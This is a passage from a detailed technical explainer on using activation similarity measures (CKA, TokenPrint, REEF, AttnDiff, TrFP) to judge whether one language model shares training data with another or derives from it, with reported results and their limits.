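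Language models show a similar division. In the same paper, six models that predict the next token had a median score of 0.907 with one another. Four BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of a word, had a median of 0.815 with one another. The median between the two groups was 0.390. The groups differ in both design and training objective, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

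The comparison that included FLAN-T5 has the same difficulty, because FLAN-T5's encoder also uses the text on both sides of a word. Its CKA with three next-token models was 0.11 or less, while those three scored 0.16 to 0.42 with one another. Neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups of pairs. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 for pairs that included FLAN-T5 and from 0.19 to 0.43 for the rest.

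These divisions matter little for two ordinary chatbots. Both are almost certainly Transformers trained to predict the next token, as are most of the models an investigator could compare them with. Because nearly every candidate shares this design, it cannot identify which one is B's source.

### Recognizing a design and recognizing a parent

Radwan also tested whether similarity can serve as a fingerprint for vision encoders. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

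Calibrated CKA distinguished families from unrelated models well, with an AUC of 0.92. The median score was 0.669 within families and 0.547 between unrelated models. The AUC was even higher, at 0.986, for seven versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, trained separately with different seeds and recipes. Their median score with one another was 0.776, compared with 0.635 for pairs with different architectures. None of the seven started from another's weights, so if two models share an architecture, a score well above the usual level for unrelated models is not evidence of copying. Shared training data may also have contributed to these scores.

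Identifying a parent was much harder. Radwan looked for the most similar candidate to each of eight encoders derived from known originals, and found the true parent for only four. The AUC for lineage was 0.678. Versions stored at lower precision were easy to trace, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. But the models derived from EfficientNet-B0 were closer to MobileNetV3, a separate network with a related design, than to their parent, and removing 90% of a model's weights also prevented the method from identifying its parent. In an earlier test that imitated such changes by altering only the recorded activations, the method had found the right original every time under realistic conditions, so tests of that kind can make a fingerprint look more reliable than it is.

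Attempts to reconstruct a whole family tree also failed, and the method identified both parents of a merged model in only one of six cases. CKA is symmetric, so it could not have shown which of two models came first.

These results are for image models, and eight derived models are a small sample. They still illustrate a general problem with choosing the most similar candidate as the parent. If the true parent is not among the candidates, or the derived model has changed a lot, the method may return another model with a similar design.

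### Using architecture as a control

An investigator would rarely learn anything new from even a reliable test for architecture. Developers who release a model's weights normally also publish its layer design, width, depth and tokenizer, because nobody could run the model without them. Anyone who can record B's activations can look these up.

The published design is more useful for choosing reference models. If A and B both have the Llama design, the investigator can compare A with OpenLLaMA and Amber on the same prompts, layers and score. If A scores 0.70 with both and 0.72 with B, the design and ordinary convergence could explain the match with B. If A scores 0.97 with B, the design cannot explain the higher score, because all four models have it. The extra similarity could come from inherited weights, from distillation or from training data that A and B share and the other two lack.

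## How much of a match comes from shared training data?

If model A matches model B better than it matches other models of the same design, overlapping training data is one possible reason. The two developers may have used the same documents, different documents from one source, or the same broad kind of text. Experiments suggest that the kind of text affects a similarity score much more than the individual documents do.

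### Varying the proportion of shared examples

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, ran a small version of the experiment that splits one collection between two models. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common, from none to all. For image networks, they kept this share the same in every class, so both networks learned the same classes and only the individual pictures differed. For language models, they used blocks of the text collection instead of classes. They trained image networks with ten random seeds per training set and language models with six, and compared the pairs with CKA.

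| Network | Training data | CKA with no examples in common | CKA with all examples in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Small language model | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are approximate values from trend lines. Sharing every example instead of none raised the score by about 0.12 for the image classifiers and 0.07 for the language models, so most of the final score was present with no shared examples. Two classifiers with the same design and the same training pictures still reached only 0.57, well short of 1, presumably because of chance elements such as their starting weights.

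The autoencoder in this experiment compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. To do this well, it has to preserve most of what distinguishes one picture from another, which probably pushes any two such networks towards the same arrangement. Shared data could raise a score of 0.99 by almost nothing, so the flat result does not rule out an effect of shared data.

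A later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, includes large language models and describes the result more cautiously. The effect of overlap is clear for models that classify pictures or text but weaker for models that generate text, such as A and B.

### Why different documents teach much the same thing

Two halves of Shakespeare's works share a grammar, most of their common words and many turns of phrase, even though they have no lines in common. A model trained to predict the next word learns mainly these regularities, and it can learn them from either half. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained on separate samples of face pictures also ended up similar.

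Networks trained on different datasets can still develop similar layers. Kornblith and colleagues found this in the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Both were much less similar to untrained networks, so the match came from training and not just from the architecture.

Separate samples of text also become more alike as they get larger. If a phrase occurs once per million words on average, and its occurrences are independent, a sample of 10 million words contains it about 10 times, give or take 3, so two samples could easily differ by a third or more. A sample of 10 billion words contains it about 10,000 times, give or take 100, and two such samples would typically differ by only 1 or 2%. Models trained on them would receive almost the same information about the phrase. They could still differ on names and facts that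 occur only a few times in the whole collection, so rare material is the most promising place to look for signs of shared documents.

Changing the kind of text seems to have a much larger effect. Parra's Python and machine-code models matched much less closely than models trained on the same data, although the Shakespeare experiment used different models and test inputs.

### The same pictures with different tasks

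Data and task usually change together. If two classifiers have more classes in common, they also have more pictures in common, and a rise in similarity could come from either. Li and colleagues separated the two with a set of 800,000 artificial pictures that vary in shape, digit and colour. Both networks in a pair always trained on the same pictures, and only the labels changed:

| What the two networks learned to recognize | Number of classes | CKA |
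|---|---|---|
| One the shape, the other the digit | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
| Two properties each, one of them in common | 80 or 100 | 0.33 |
| Both the shape, digit and colour together | 800 | 0.65 |

The scores are again approximate values from a trend line. When the networks were trained on identical pictures with unrelated labels, the match almost disappeared. This is probably because a network trained to recognize shapes groups all the triangles together, whatever digit they appear with, while a network trained on digits groups all the sevens together. If shapes and digits are combined at random, knowing that two pictures share a shape does not help predict whether they share a digit, so the two tables of similarities are unrelated.

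Shared data is therefore not enough to produce a match. The training tasks must also lead both networks to learn the same things from it. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the task, because the number of classes rises along with the overlap, and a network that must tell 800 classes apart needs to keep more detail than one that separates eight. Research on other vision models also suggests that the task matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that the training objective strongly affects whether two models with similar representations of one set of images also have similar representations of another.

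Data and task are harder to separate for two chatbots. Both learn to predict the next token of their training text, so if A and B trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, they also had the same correct answers to learn. Unlike the shape and digit networks, two ordinary language models cannot share all their training data and have unrelated labels.

### From activations to lists of words

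*TokenPrint* compares finished language models, with up to 32 billion weights, whose training histories are at least partly public. Its method avoids the problem of unmatched coordinates by turning each activation into a list of words:

1. Give both models the same 250 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The prompts cover 13 subject areas, including code, history, mathematics and Chinese-language knowledge.
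2. Record the last token's activation at a late layer. The main results use layer L − 2 of a model with L layers, the near-final layer.
3. Apply the model's own output head, the matrix that normally converts the last activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores, written out as text without surrounding spaces.
5. For each prompt, divide the number of strings that appear in both models' lists by the number that appear in either, and average the results.

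In symbols, the score for models a and b is

S(a, b) = (1/|P|) Σₚ |Fₐ(p) ∩ F_b(p)| / |Fₐ(p) ∪ F_b(p)|

where P is the set of prompts and Fₐ(p) is model a's list for prompt p. If two lists of 20 share 12 strings, they contain 28 different strings between them, and the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. The calculation works for models of any width because each model's output head translates its private coordinates into words.

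Two lists can also overlap because some tokens are common almost everywhere, whatever the prompt. The researchers estimate this overlap by pairing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They average the overlap over 200 such mismatches and subtract it from the score, which is the same idea as the permutation null. At the near-final layer, the mismatched overlap averages about 0.09 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.05 for models with different ones. Lists drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would overlap by less than 0.0001, so nearly all of this background overlap comes from certain tokens being common across prompts.

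The correction does not account for cases where two tokenizers split the same word differently. One list may contain a whole word and the other only its first syllable, which counts as a disagreement. Corrected scores between models with different tokenizers are therefore probably too low.

### Shared data compared with other relationships

The main comparison in *TokenPrint* covers 32 models from nine developer families. These are the averages at the near-final layer:

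| Documented relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base model | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The pairs with identical data come from three Pythia models, with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion weights. These models cannot have inherited one another's weights, but their corrected score is about twice that of models with no documented relationship. A raw score of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 13 strings in common out of 20, and 0.22 to about seven. On this measure, models that share only their data and training recipe can match as well as some models that share weights.

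The table does not show that shared data makes models more alike than inherited weights do. Each of the three fine-tuned pairs is a Qwen or Llama model and the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek made from it by heavy further training. Their raw scores vary widely, at 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. The closest pair among all 32 models, Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-following version, scored 0.81, but the number of pairs in each category indicates that the researchers counted it as same-lineage. Moving it to the fine-tuned category would raise that category's raw average to about 0.50, slightly above the figure for identical data.

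The gap between same-family and cross-family overlap depends on the type of prompt. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the overlap between Qwen models on Chinese-language prompts was 6.2 times the overlap between Qwen and Llama models. On code, it was less than twice as large (0.14 versus 0.08). A plausible explanation is that the developers trained on different amounts or kinds of Chinese text but much of the same public code, although the two families also have different tokenizers.

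### Changing the developer, tokenizer and architecture

Other things the Pythia models share could also contribute to their match. The order of the training text is the easiest to test, because a second set of Pythia models was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, in a different order. The order made no detectable difference. At the near-final layer, pairs of different sizes had a raw score of 0.463 if they were trained on the text in the same order and 0.462 if they were not.

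The researchers also compared Pythia with models that other projects had trained on the Pile. They computed these scores from the models' final outputs instead of the near-final layer, so the numbers belong to a different scale from the previous table:

| Models compared | Main difference | Pairs | Corrected score at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models with one another | Size | 3 | 0.43 |
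| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Project | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile | Architecture | 6 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | Developer, tokenizer and recipe | 12 | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | | 6 | 0.15 |

Pythia is a Transformer and RWKV-4-Pile is a recurrent network, yet they matched as well as the Pythia models did with one another. This agrees with Jalouzot and colleagues' finding that a model's broad architecture contributes little to its similarity to others. The comparison is less informative about tokenizers, because *TokenPrint* describes RWKV's tokenizer as different in one passage but elsewhere treats these pairs as having the same tokenizer. Cerebras-GPT, a clearer test of the tokenizer's effect, scored lower, as one would expect if different tokenizers hide some of the agreement. Its score was still more than twice that of models with no documented relationship.

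These controls do not rule out age as an explanation. All the models trained on the Pile date from 2022 or 2023, while most of the 32 models in the main comparison are newer, and Jalouzot and colleagues found that release date was the best predictor of similarity. To check whether the high scores arise because Pythia models are base models, without later training to follow instructions, the researchers added three other base models, GPT-2-XL, OPT-6.7B and OLMo-2-7B. Pairs of base models from different projects averaged a raw score of 0.23 at the near-final layer, close to the usual figure for unrelated models. The highest scores, 0.40 for GPT-2 and OPT and 0.34 to 0.37 for OPT and Pythia, were for models with documented overlap in their training data. But these models are also among the oldest in the comparison, so these results do not separate the effect of shared data from that of age.

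### Similarity early in training

The Pythia developers published saved versions of their models from throughout training, so we can see when two models become similar. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B had a corrected score of 0.25 after only 0.7% of their training. The score peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% and ended at 0.34, close to the average near the final layer for pairs trained on identical data.

The researchers used 121 prompts with one clear answer to test whether knowing the same facts could explain the early rise. After 0.7% of training, the correct answer was among the top 20 strings for only 2% of these prompts. The two models were therefore already similar before they could have agreed by knowing the same facts, such as capitals and dates. The similarity of both models to Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 throughout.

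This is good evidence that the early similarity doesn't come from the models converging on the same facts, but weaker evidence that it comes from shared data. A model early in training has learned mainly common words and short phrases, and two such models might produce similar lists even if they learned from different text. Comparing them with Qwen2.5-7B doesn't test this, because the released version had finished training. A better control would be a second model stopped equally early, with the same tokenizer but different training text.

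### Matching words and matching clusters

The three identical-data pairs are too few to establish the size of an effect, especially since they come from only three models, each of which appears in two pairs. *TokenPrint* gives margins of error of at most 0.013 for the category averages, but these show how much the averages depend on the choice of prompts, not how much another set of models trained on one collection would differ. Scores in different categories also overlap, so *TokenPrint* treats its averages as reference ranges for groups of models, not as thresholds for judging a single pair.

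The results also do not directly measure how much shared data raises CKA or any other comparison of clusters. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves, for a class of models that includes ordinary language models, that nearly identical output probabilities do not guarantee similar activations. A and B could therefore predict much the same words after every prompt about spiders and still have animal clusters with different shapes.

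The word lists were also most informative near the output. A random pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a random pair from different groups 90% of the time at the output, 86% at the near-final layer and 70% halfway through. The halfway figure may be low because the output head is not designed to read activations from the middle of a model. Three quarters of the way through Qwen3-32B, for example, the lists had almost nothing in common with the model's own final lists. Shared data could affect the middle layers in ways this method does not detect.

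### Same corpus, same web or same document

"A and B share training data" can mean that both developers used a particular corpus, such as the Pile, that both drew on the public web, though perhaps not the same pages, or that both models learned from a specific document. Copyright holders often want to know about the specific document. A similarity score offers some evidence about a common corpus but very little about a particular document.

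Almost all large language models are trained on web text. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Two models with no documented relationship may therefore share a lot of training text, which probably contributes to the 0.17 similarity for such pairs in *TokenPrint*. The difference between 0.17 and 0.35 is therefore not the total effect of shared data, but the extra similarity of models trained on one fixed corpus, along with the effect of anything else those models share.

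Even the higher figure may not require that the models were trained on the same documents. The Pile is a particular mixture of sources, and two models trained on separate halves of it would learn from the same mixture. The Shakespeare experiment suggests that such models could score nearly as high as models trained on the whole collection, though that result came from small models and may not hold at this scale. If it does, a high score is better evidence that two developers used similar collections than that they used the same files.

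Models trained on overlapping web text can also look as if one was derived from the other. GPT-2 and OPT were trained separately, but their raw score of 0.40 is about the same as the average for the models fine-tuned from a known base. *TokenPrint* includes a short proof that no score computed only from outputs can avoid this problem. If two different histories would give a pair of models the same outputs, the pair would get the same score either way.

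The stage of training at which models share data probably matters as well. Chatbots first learn from a large general corpus and then from a much smaller set of example answers, a stage called fine-tuning. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) maps fine-tuned models by the probabilities they assign to text. Models on the map are grouped mainly by family rather than by fine-tuning examples, and increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 20,000 moved them only slightly. If A and B come from different families and share only some fine-tuning examples, an overall comparison may reveal little.

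A single document is even harder to detect. If one document took one of the 250 prompts from no strings in common to a perfect match, the average score would rise by 1/250, or 0.004, which is well within the margin of error. CKA would be no more sensitive, judging by the Shakespeare result. Sharing all the text raised CKA by 0.07, so sharing a document that makes up 1% of the text would add about 0.0007 if the effect is proportional.

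An investigator could write prompts about details that appear only in the disputed document, like the invented spider species in the earlier example. Agreement on several of these details would be much stronger evidence than a small rise in an average, though B might have learned them from a copy or summary of the document. Membership inference tests more directly whether particular examples were in a model's training data. It can test B without comparing its activations with A's.

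## Can activation similarity tell a derived model from an unrelated one?

Inherited weights should leave a stronger trace than shared documents, because a derived model starts with everything its parent learned. The best results for detecting that trace come from REEF, which compares a "victim" model with a "suspect" one. Later measurements using nominally the same procedure are much less favourable.

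### The case for REEF

Zhang and colleagues gave the same 200 TruthfulQA prompts to Llama-2-7B, the victim model, and to each suspect model. They computed ordinary linear CKA between every layer of Llama-2-7B and every layer of the suspect. Averaged over all layer pairs, CKA was 0.96 for models derived from Llama-2-7B and 0.24 for unrelated models such as Qwen-1.5-7B, Baichuan-2-7B and Mistral-7B. At layer 18 the figures were 0.997 and 0.22, and the later tests used only that layer.

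Those tests covered most of the common ways of altering a model. Six developers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 5 million and 700 billion tokens, and all six resulting models scored above 0.99. The most heavily trained, a mathematics model called Llemma-7B, still scored 0.996 after additional training about a third as long as Llama-2-7B's original training on 2 trillion tokens. The Sheared-LLaMA models, which other researchers made by pruning Llama-2-7B to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, scored at least 0.93. A model merged from three others scored 0.94 to 0.96 with each of its parents. Reordering the dimensions left the score at exactly 1, as the formula for CKA guarantees.

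The paper also reports high scores for FuseChat, a merged model, but its three scores are identical to those for the 2.7-billion-weight pruned models. One set is probably a copying error, so the FuseChat result is not reliable evidence.

The number and type of prompts affected the unrelated models' scores most. Those scores fell as Zhang and colleagues added prompts and settled below 0.2 after 200 to 300 prompts, as they would if small samples had inflated them. Derived models stayed near 1 throughout. The gap between derived and unrelated models was only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people, compared with 0.8 on TruthfulQA. If the derived models still scored close to 1 on ToxiGen, the unrelated ones must have scored about 0.5.

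### Why a fine-tuned copy stays close

Many arrangements of the same prompts would work equally well for a language model, and which one it learns depends partly on chance. For example, Parra's small models had similarity scores as low as 0.69 with one another when they shared their design and training data but not their random seed. Fine-tuning starts from one finished arrangement. Training on the new examples changes whatever produces wrong answers but puts little pressure on the rest, so many of the parent model's accidental features remain.

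CKA also tolerates moderate changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, a paper by a different team from the one behind REEF, prove a limit on how far the score can fall. Let K and L be the two models' centred tables of dot products, and let ε be the size of the difference between them relative to K:

ε = ‖K − L‖_F / ‖K‖_F

If ε is less than 1, then

1 − CKA ≤ 2ε²

If fine-tuning changes the table of activations by 10%, CKA is at least 0.98. The weights can change much more than the activations. Tang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.51 between the weights of Llemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, but a CKA of 0.998 between the two models' activations.

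### The same procedure on newer models

Tang and colleagues applied REEF's settings to 14 models, the base and instruct versions of the seven models they had compared before. An instruct version is a base model trained further to follow instructions, so the 14 models include seven related pairs, one per family. The other 84 pairs combine models from different families.

| Score | Average of 7 related pairs | Average of 84 other pairs |
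|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

With ordinary CKA, all 84 pairs scored above 0.5, the threshold Tang and colleagues take from earlier work on fingerprinting. Debiasing lowered the average for both related and other pairs, but their scores still overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a higher debiased CKA with Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) than with its own instruct version (0.674).

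Those two Qwen base models both come from Alibaba and probably share training data and parts of their recipe. Tang and colleagues call them unrelated only in the sense that neither derives from the other. Twelve of the 84 pairs share a developer in this way, because three of the seven families are Qwen models. These pairs cannot explain the high average. Even if all 12 scored a perfect 1, the other 72 would have to average 0.67 for the overall figure to reach 0.718.

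A larger test compared the same 14 models with 56 candidates, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. REEF scores averaged 0.889 for the 98 related pairs and 0.728 for the 672 unrelated pairs. Every pair scored at least 0.5, so an investigator using that threshold would have declared them all related. A higher threshold would correctly exclude some unrelated models but also miss some derived ones.

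Tang and colleagues have a stake in this result because they propose a competing method. But all 14 models have public weights, so other researchers can check the scores.

### Why the two sets of scores disagree

The two experiments used the same score, layer, collection of questions and number of prompts, but their averages for unrelated models were far apart, at 0.22 and 0.72. The papers on REEF, AttnDiff and *TokenPrint* do not explain the gap, and neither do Tang and colleagues.

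The sample size cannot be responsible. Both experiments used 200 prompts, and debiasing lowered the average for unrelated pairs by only 0.07.

The choice of models may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues compared everything with Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023. Most of the models in the later test are newer and more capable, and may have converged further. *ATTNDIFF* offers some support for this. It reports REEF scores between Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models, and its figures imply that all 33 scored below 0.5. It is unclear how many of these scores are new measurements, because the paper's REEF scores for several derived models match the originals to the last digit. REEF's results for FuseLLM-7B are evidence against a simple difference between old and new models, because they implied a CKA of 0.65 to 0.69 between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA.

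The choice of models is not the whole explanation, because the two papers also disagree about some of the same pairs. These are their REEF scores for models derived from Llama-2-7B:

| Derived model | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 500 billion further tokens | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Llemma, 700 billion further tokens | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, just after pruning | 0.937 | 0.674 |
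| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, after further training | 0.968 | 0.573 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, chat version | 0.971 | 0.424 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, just after pruning | 0.928 | 0.631 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, after further training | 0.970 | 0.674 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, chat version | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The fine-tuned models agree almost perfectly but most of the pruned ones do not, so some detail of the procedure must differ. It could be the token position, since Tang and colleagues used the last token of each question and the REEF paper does not specify which token. It could also be the form of the prompts, since TruthfulQA supplies answers as well as questions.

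The last row of the table is odd in both papers. It shows the chat version of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, which is a fine-tuned copy of the base model in the row above. In the later measurements, the base model scored only 0.674 with Llama-2-7B, so fine-tuning would have had to undo nearly all the effects of pruning and retraining to produce the chat version's score. A mislabeled model or a measurement error seems more likely.

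A few very large dimensions could also produce much of the discrepancy. Suppose that 90% of the variance in a model's activations lies along one direction, and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Suppose also that fine-tuning preserves the large direction and completely scrambles the rest. With unlimited prompts, the CKA between the model and its copy would be

0.9² / (0.9² + 1,000 × 0.0001²) = 0.81 / 0.81001 = 0.99999

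The CKA score would be almost perfect even though the copy had kept only one direction. If two unrelated models each had one dominant direction, their CKA would be roughly the squared correlation between the prompts' positions along those two directions. It could be close to 1 if both positions depended on the prompt's length, or close to 0 if one depended on length and the other on subject.

A dominant direction in Llama-2-7B could therefore explain both its very high scores with fine-tuned copies and its low scores with unrelated models. It might also explain why Code Llama matched its parent almost perfectly after training on 500 billion more tokens, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored only 0.674 with its instruct version. An investigator could easily test this conjecture by removing the few largest directions from every model's activations and checking whether the scores above 0.99 stay that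 high.

### Near-identity and moderate similarity

The gap between CKA scores of 0.99 and 0.84 is larger than it looks. Because CKA is a cosine, when an investigator rescales one table of similarities to fit the other as closely as possible, a score of s leaves a difference of √(1 − s²) times the other table's size. That difference is 14% at 0.99, 54% at 0.84, the average for base and instruct pairs, and 69% at 0.72, the average for unrelated pairs.

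The highest debiased score among the separately trained models in the seven-model comparison was 0.80. If B scores 0.99 with A, and models known not to derive from A score 0.8 or less on the same prompts, convergence is a poor explanation for the difference. Testing these unrelated models is essential because some prompts, such as the long picture descriptions Koepke and colleagues used, make almost any two models look similar.

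Scores between about 0.6 and 0.85 are much less informative, because derived and unrelated models both fall in that range. Tang and colleagues found that quantized versions of three models scored only 0.73 to 0.85 with their originals. This is surprising, since storing weights at lower precision should barely change the activations, and Radwan found scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for quantized image models. Tang and colleagues may have compared quantized instruct models with original base models, in which case instruction training would account for most of the difference.

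A low score also does not prove that two models are unrelated. The chat version of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B derives from Llama-2-7B, but the pair scored 0.424 in the later measurements, lower than any unrelated pair in the 14-model test.

### Comparing attention instead

AttnDiff, the method in *ATTNDIFF*, compares how models distribute attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head decides how much every token draws on the tokens before it. These amounts form a square table, with one row and one column per token. The method works as follows:

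1. Write 60 pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as "never" and "always" in a statement about whether parallel lines intersect. The sentences cover six areas, including mathematics, code and medicine.
2. Run both sentences of a pair through the model and record every head's table.
3. Subtract one table from the other, which leaves only the changes in attention that the altered word caused.
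4. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference, which summarize its size and shape.
5. Join these values across all heads and layers into one long row per pair of sentences, and compare two models' 60 rows with CKA.

The subtraction raised the derived models' similarity scores with Llama-2-7B to 0.99, from 0.51 for Code Llama and 0.29 for Llemma. It lowered the scores of unrelated models from around 0.4 to less than 0.23.

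Zhang, Xu and colleagues then tested the method on 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.25, it identified all 36 derived models, but the reported precision of 0.818 means that it also flagged 8 of the unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it identified 28 derived models and flagged no unrelated ones. The chance that a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one was 0.988, almost the same as the 0.987 for REEF.

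The separation is narrower than the scores below 0.23 suggest. *ATTNDIFF* also reports that FuseLLM-7B, the merged model that is nearly a copy of Llama-2-7B, scored 0.996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.795 with OpenLLaMA and 0.785 with MPT-7B. As with REEF's results for FuseLLM-7B, these scores imply that Llama-2-7B itself must score between 0.73 and 0.85 with both OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B on the same sentences, although neither derives from it.

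Tang and colleagues found a similar level when they ran AttnDiff on their 56 candidates. Related pairs averaged 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, with about 71% of unrelated pairs reaching the 0.5 threshold. These averages suggest a threshold well above 0.9 might work better. But the method uses ordinary CKA on only 60 pairs of sentences, which may have inflated the 0.751 average. Zhang, Xu and colleagues themselves report that unrelated models score high when the method uses 15 or fewer sentence pairs.

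### Comparing the change from layer to layer

The method that Tang and colleagues propose, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves an activation. Let h₀ be the vector with which a prompt's last token enters the first layer, and hₗ its activation after l layers. For each prompt and layer, the method calculates

ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

The first number is the size of the layer's change relative to the activation it received. The second is the difference between that change and the one in the layer before, and the third is the total distance the activation has moved. All three depend only on lengths, so rotating or reordering a model's dimensions does not affect them. The method subtracts each layer's average over the 200 prompts, puts the three numbers on a common scale and compares two models by cosine similarity. It compares models of different depths at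 matching relative depths.

In the test with 56 candidates, TrFP's scores averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. Pruned models scored at least 0.88 with their parent, and a merged model scored about 0.80 with each of its parents. AttnDiff gave higher scores for both kinds of model, but no other method in the comparison classified every pair correctly at 0.5. The same team designed both TrFP and the test. The seven families include no pair like Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA, which have the same design but different training data. Such a pair would be a harder test if design strongly influences how far each layer moves an activation.

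Developers who know the method could also try to train away the resemblance. Tang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models with a penalty for resembling their originals. The TrFP score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on prompts used in the attack, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts. An attack on AttnDiff gave a similar result. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 sentence pairs, the score on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but it was still 0.991 on new pairs.

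Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade REEF by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-1.3B. They could not lower the similarity while also training the model on a useful task, and when they trained only for low similarity, the model produced meaningless repetition. This is weak evidence that REEF resists evasion, because their penalty on similarity applied to the model's final output scores, whereas REEF compares layer activations.

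### Searching for a parent

An investigator may want to find a model's parent among many candidates without suspecting any one in particular. *TokenPrint* tests this with five models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek named the base model for each, so the right answers are known. The search takes lists of 20 likely words from near the final layer of each model, then ranks 33 candidates by how much their lists overlap with the derived model's.

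| Derived model | Closest candidate | True parent | Parent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | 2 |

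The true parent ranked in the top two in all five cases and first in one. A random ranking would put all five parents in the top two less than once in a million attempts. But that comparison overstates the method's success, because the models' names and tokenizers already show whether the parent is a Qwen or a Llama model. The 7-billion-weight model is a better test. Tokenizer and size alone would have suggested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but ranking by word lists correctly put the mathematics version first, with a clear lead over the next candidate (0.31 to 0.24).

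In the other four cases, the closest candidate was a near relative of the true parent. Two were instruct versions of the same base model, one was a newer Qwen model, and one was another R1 distillation with a different parent. The last match may come from training on the same teacher's answers, since neither model derives from the other. The method can find close relatives of a derived model, but it cannot reliably identify the parent.

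The scores for true parents also range from 0.26 to 0.57, so the ranking is more informative than any fixed threshold. The lowest of these scores is only slightly above the average of 0.22 for models with no documented relationship, and well below the 0.40 for GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained separately.

When the researchers removed the true parent from the candidates, the closest remaining candidate still came from the same developer in all five cases. After they also removed the other R1 distillations and the instruct versions of the same base, the first candidate led the second by less than 1% in four cases and by 9% in the fifth. An investigator might therefore treat a very small lead as a sign that the parent is missing. But the lead was only about 2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B when its parent was present, and a reliable rule would need testing on other models, according to *TokenPrint*.

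## What evidence can show inherited weights or distillation?

CKA and similar scores don't depend on how a layer's dimensions are numbered. This lets researchers compare any two models, but it also discards the best evidence of inherited weights.

Each Transformer block contains a feed-forward network (MLP) with thousands of hidden units. Before training, these units differ only in their random starting weights, so it is a matter of chance whether unit 17 or unit 9,000 learns to respond to Python code. A second model trained on the same text may develop a similar unit, but there is no reason for it to be in the same position. A fine-tuned copy inherits unit 17 and normally keeps it in that position. Shared training data therefore cannot explain why many units in B resemble the units with the same numbers in A, but inherited weights can.

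### Testing for independent starting weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if their starting weights were drawn separately at random. The test treats everything else about training, including the data and its order, as a fixed procedure. Two models with separate random starts therefore count as independent even if they learned from identical data, or if one learned from the other's outputs.

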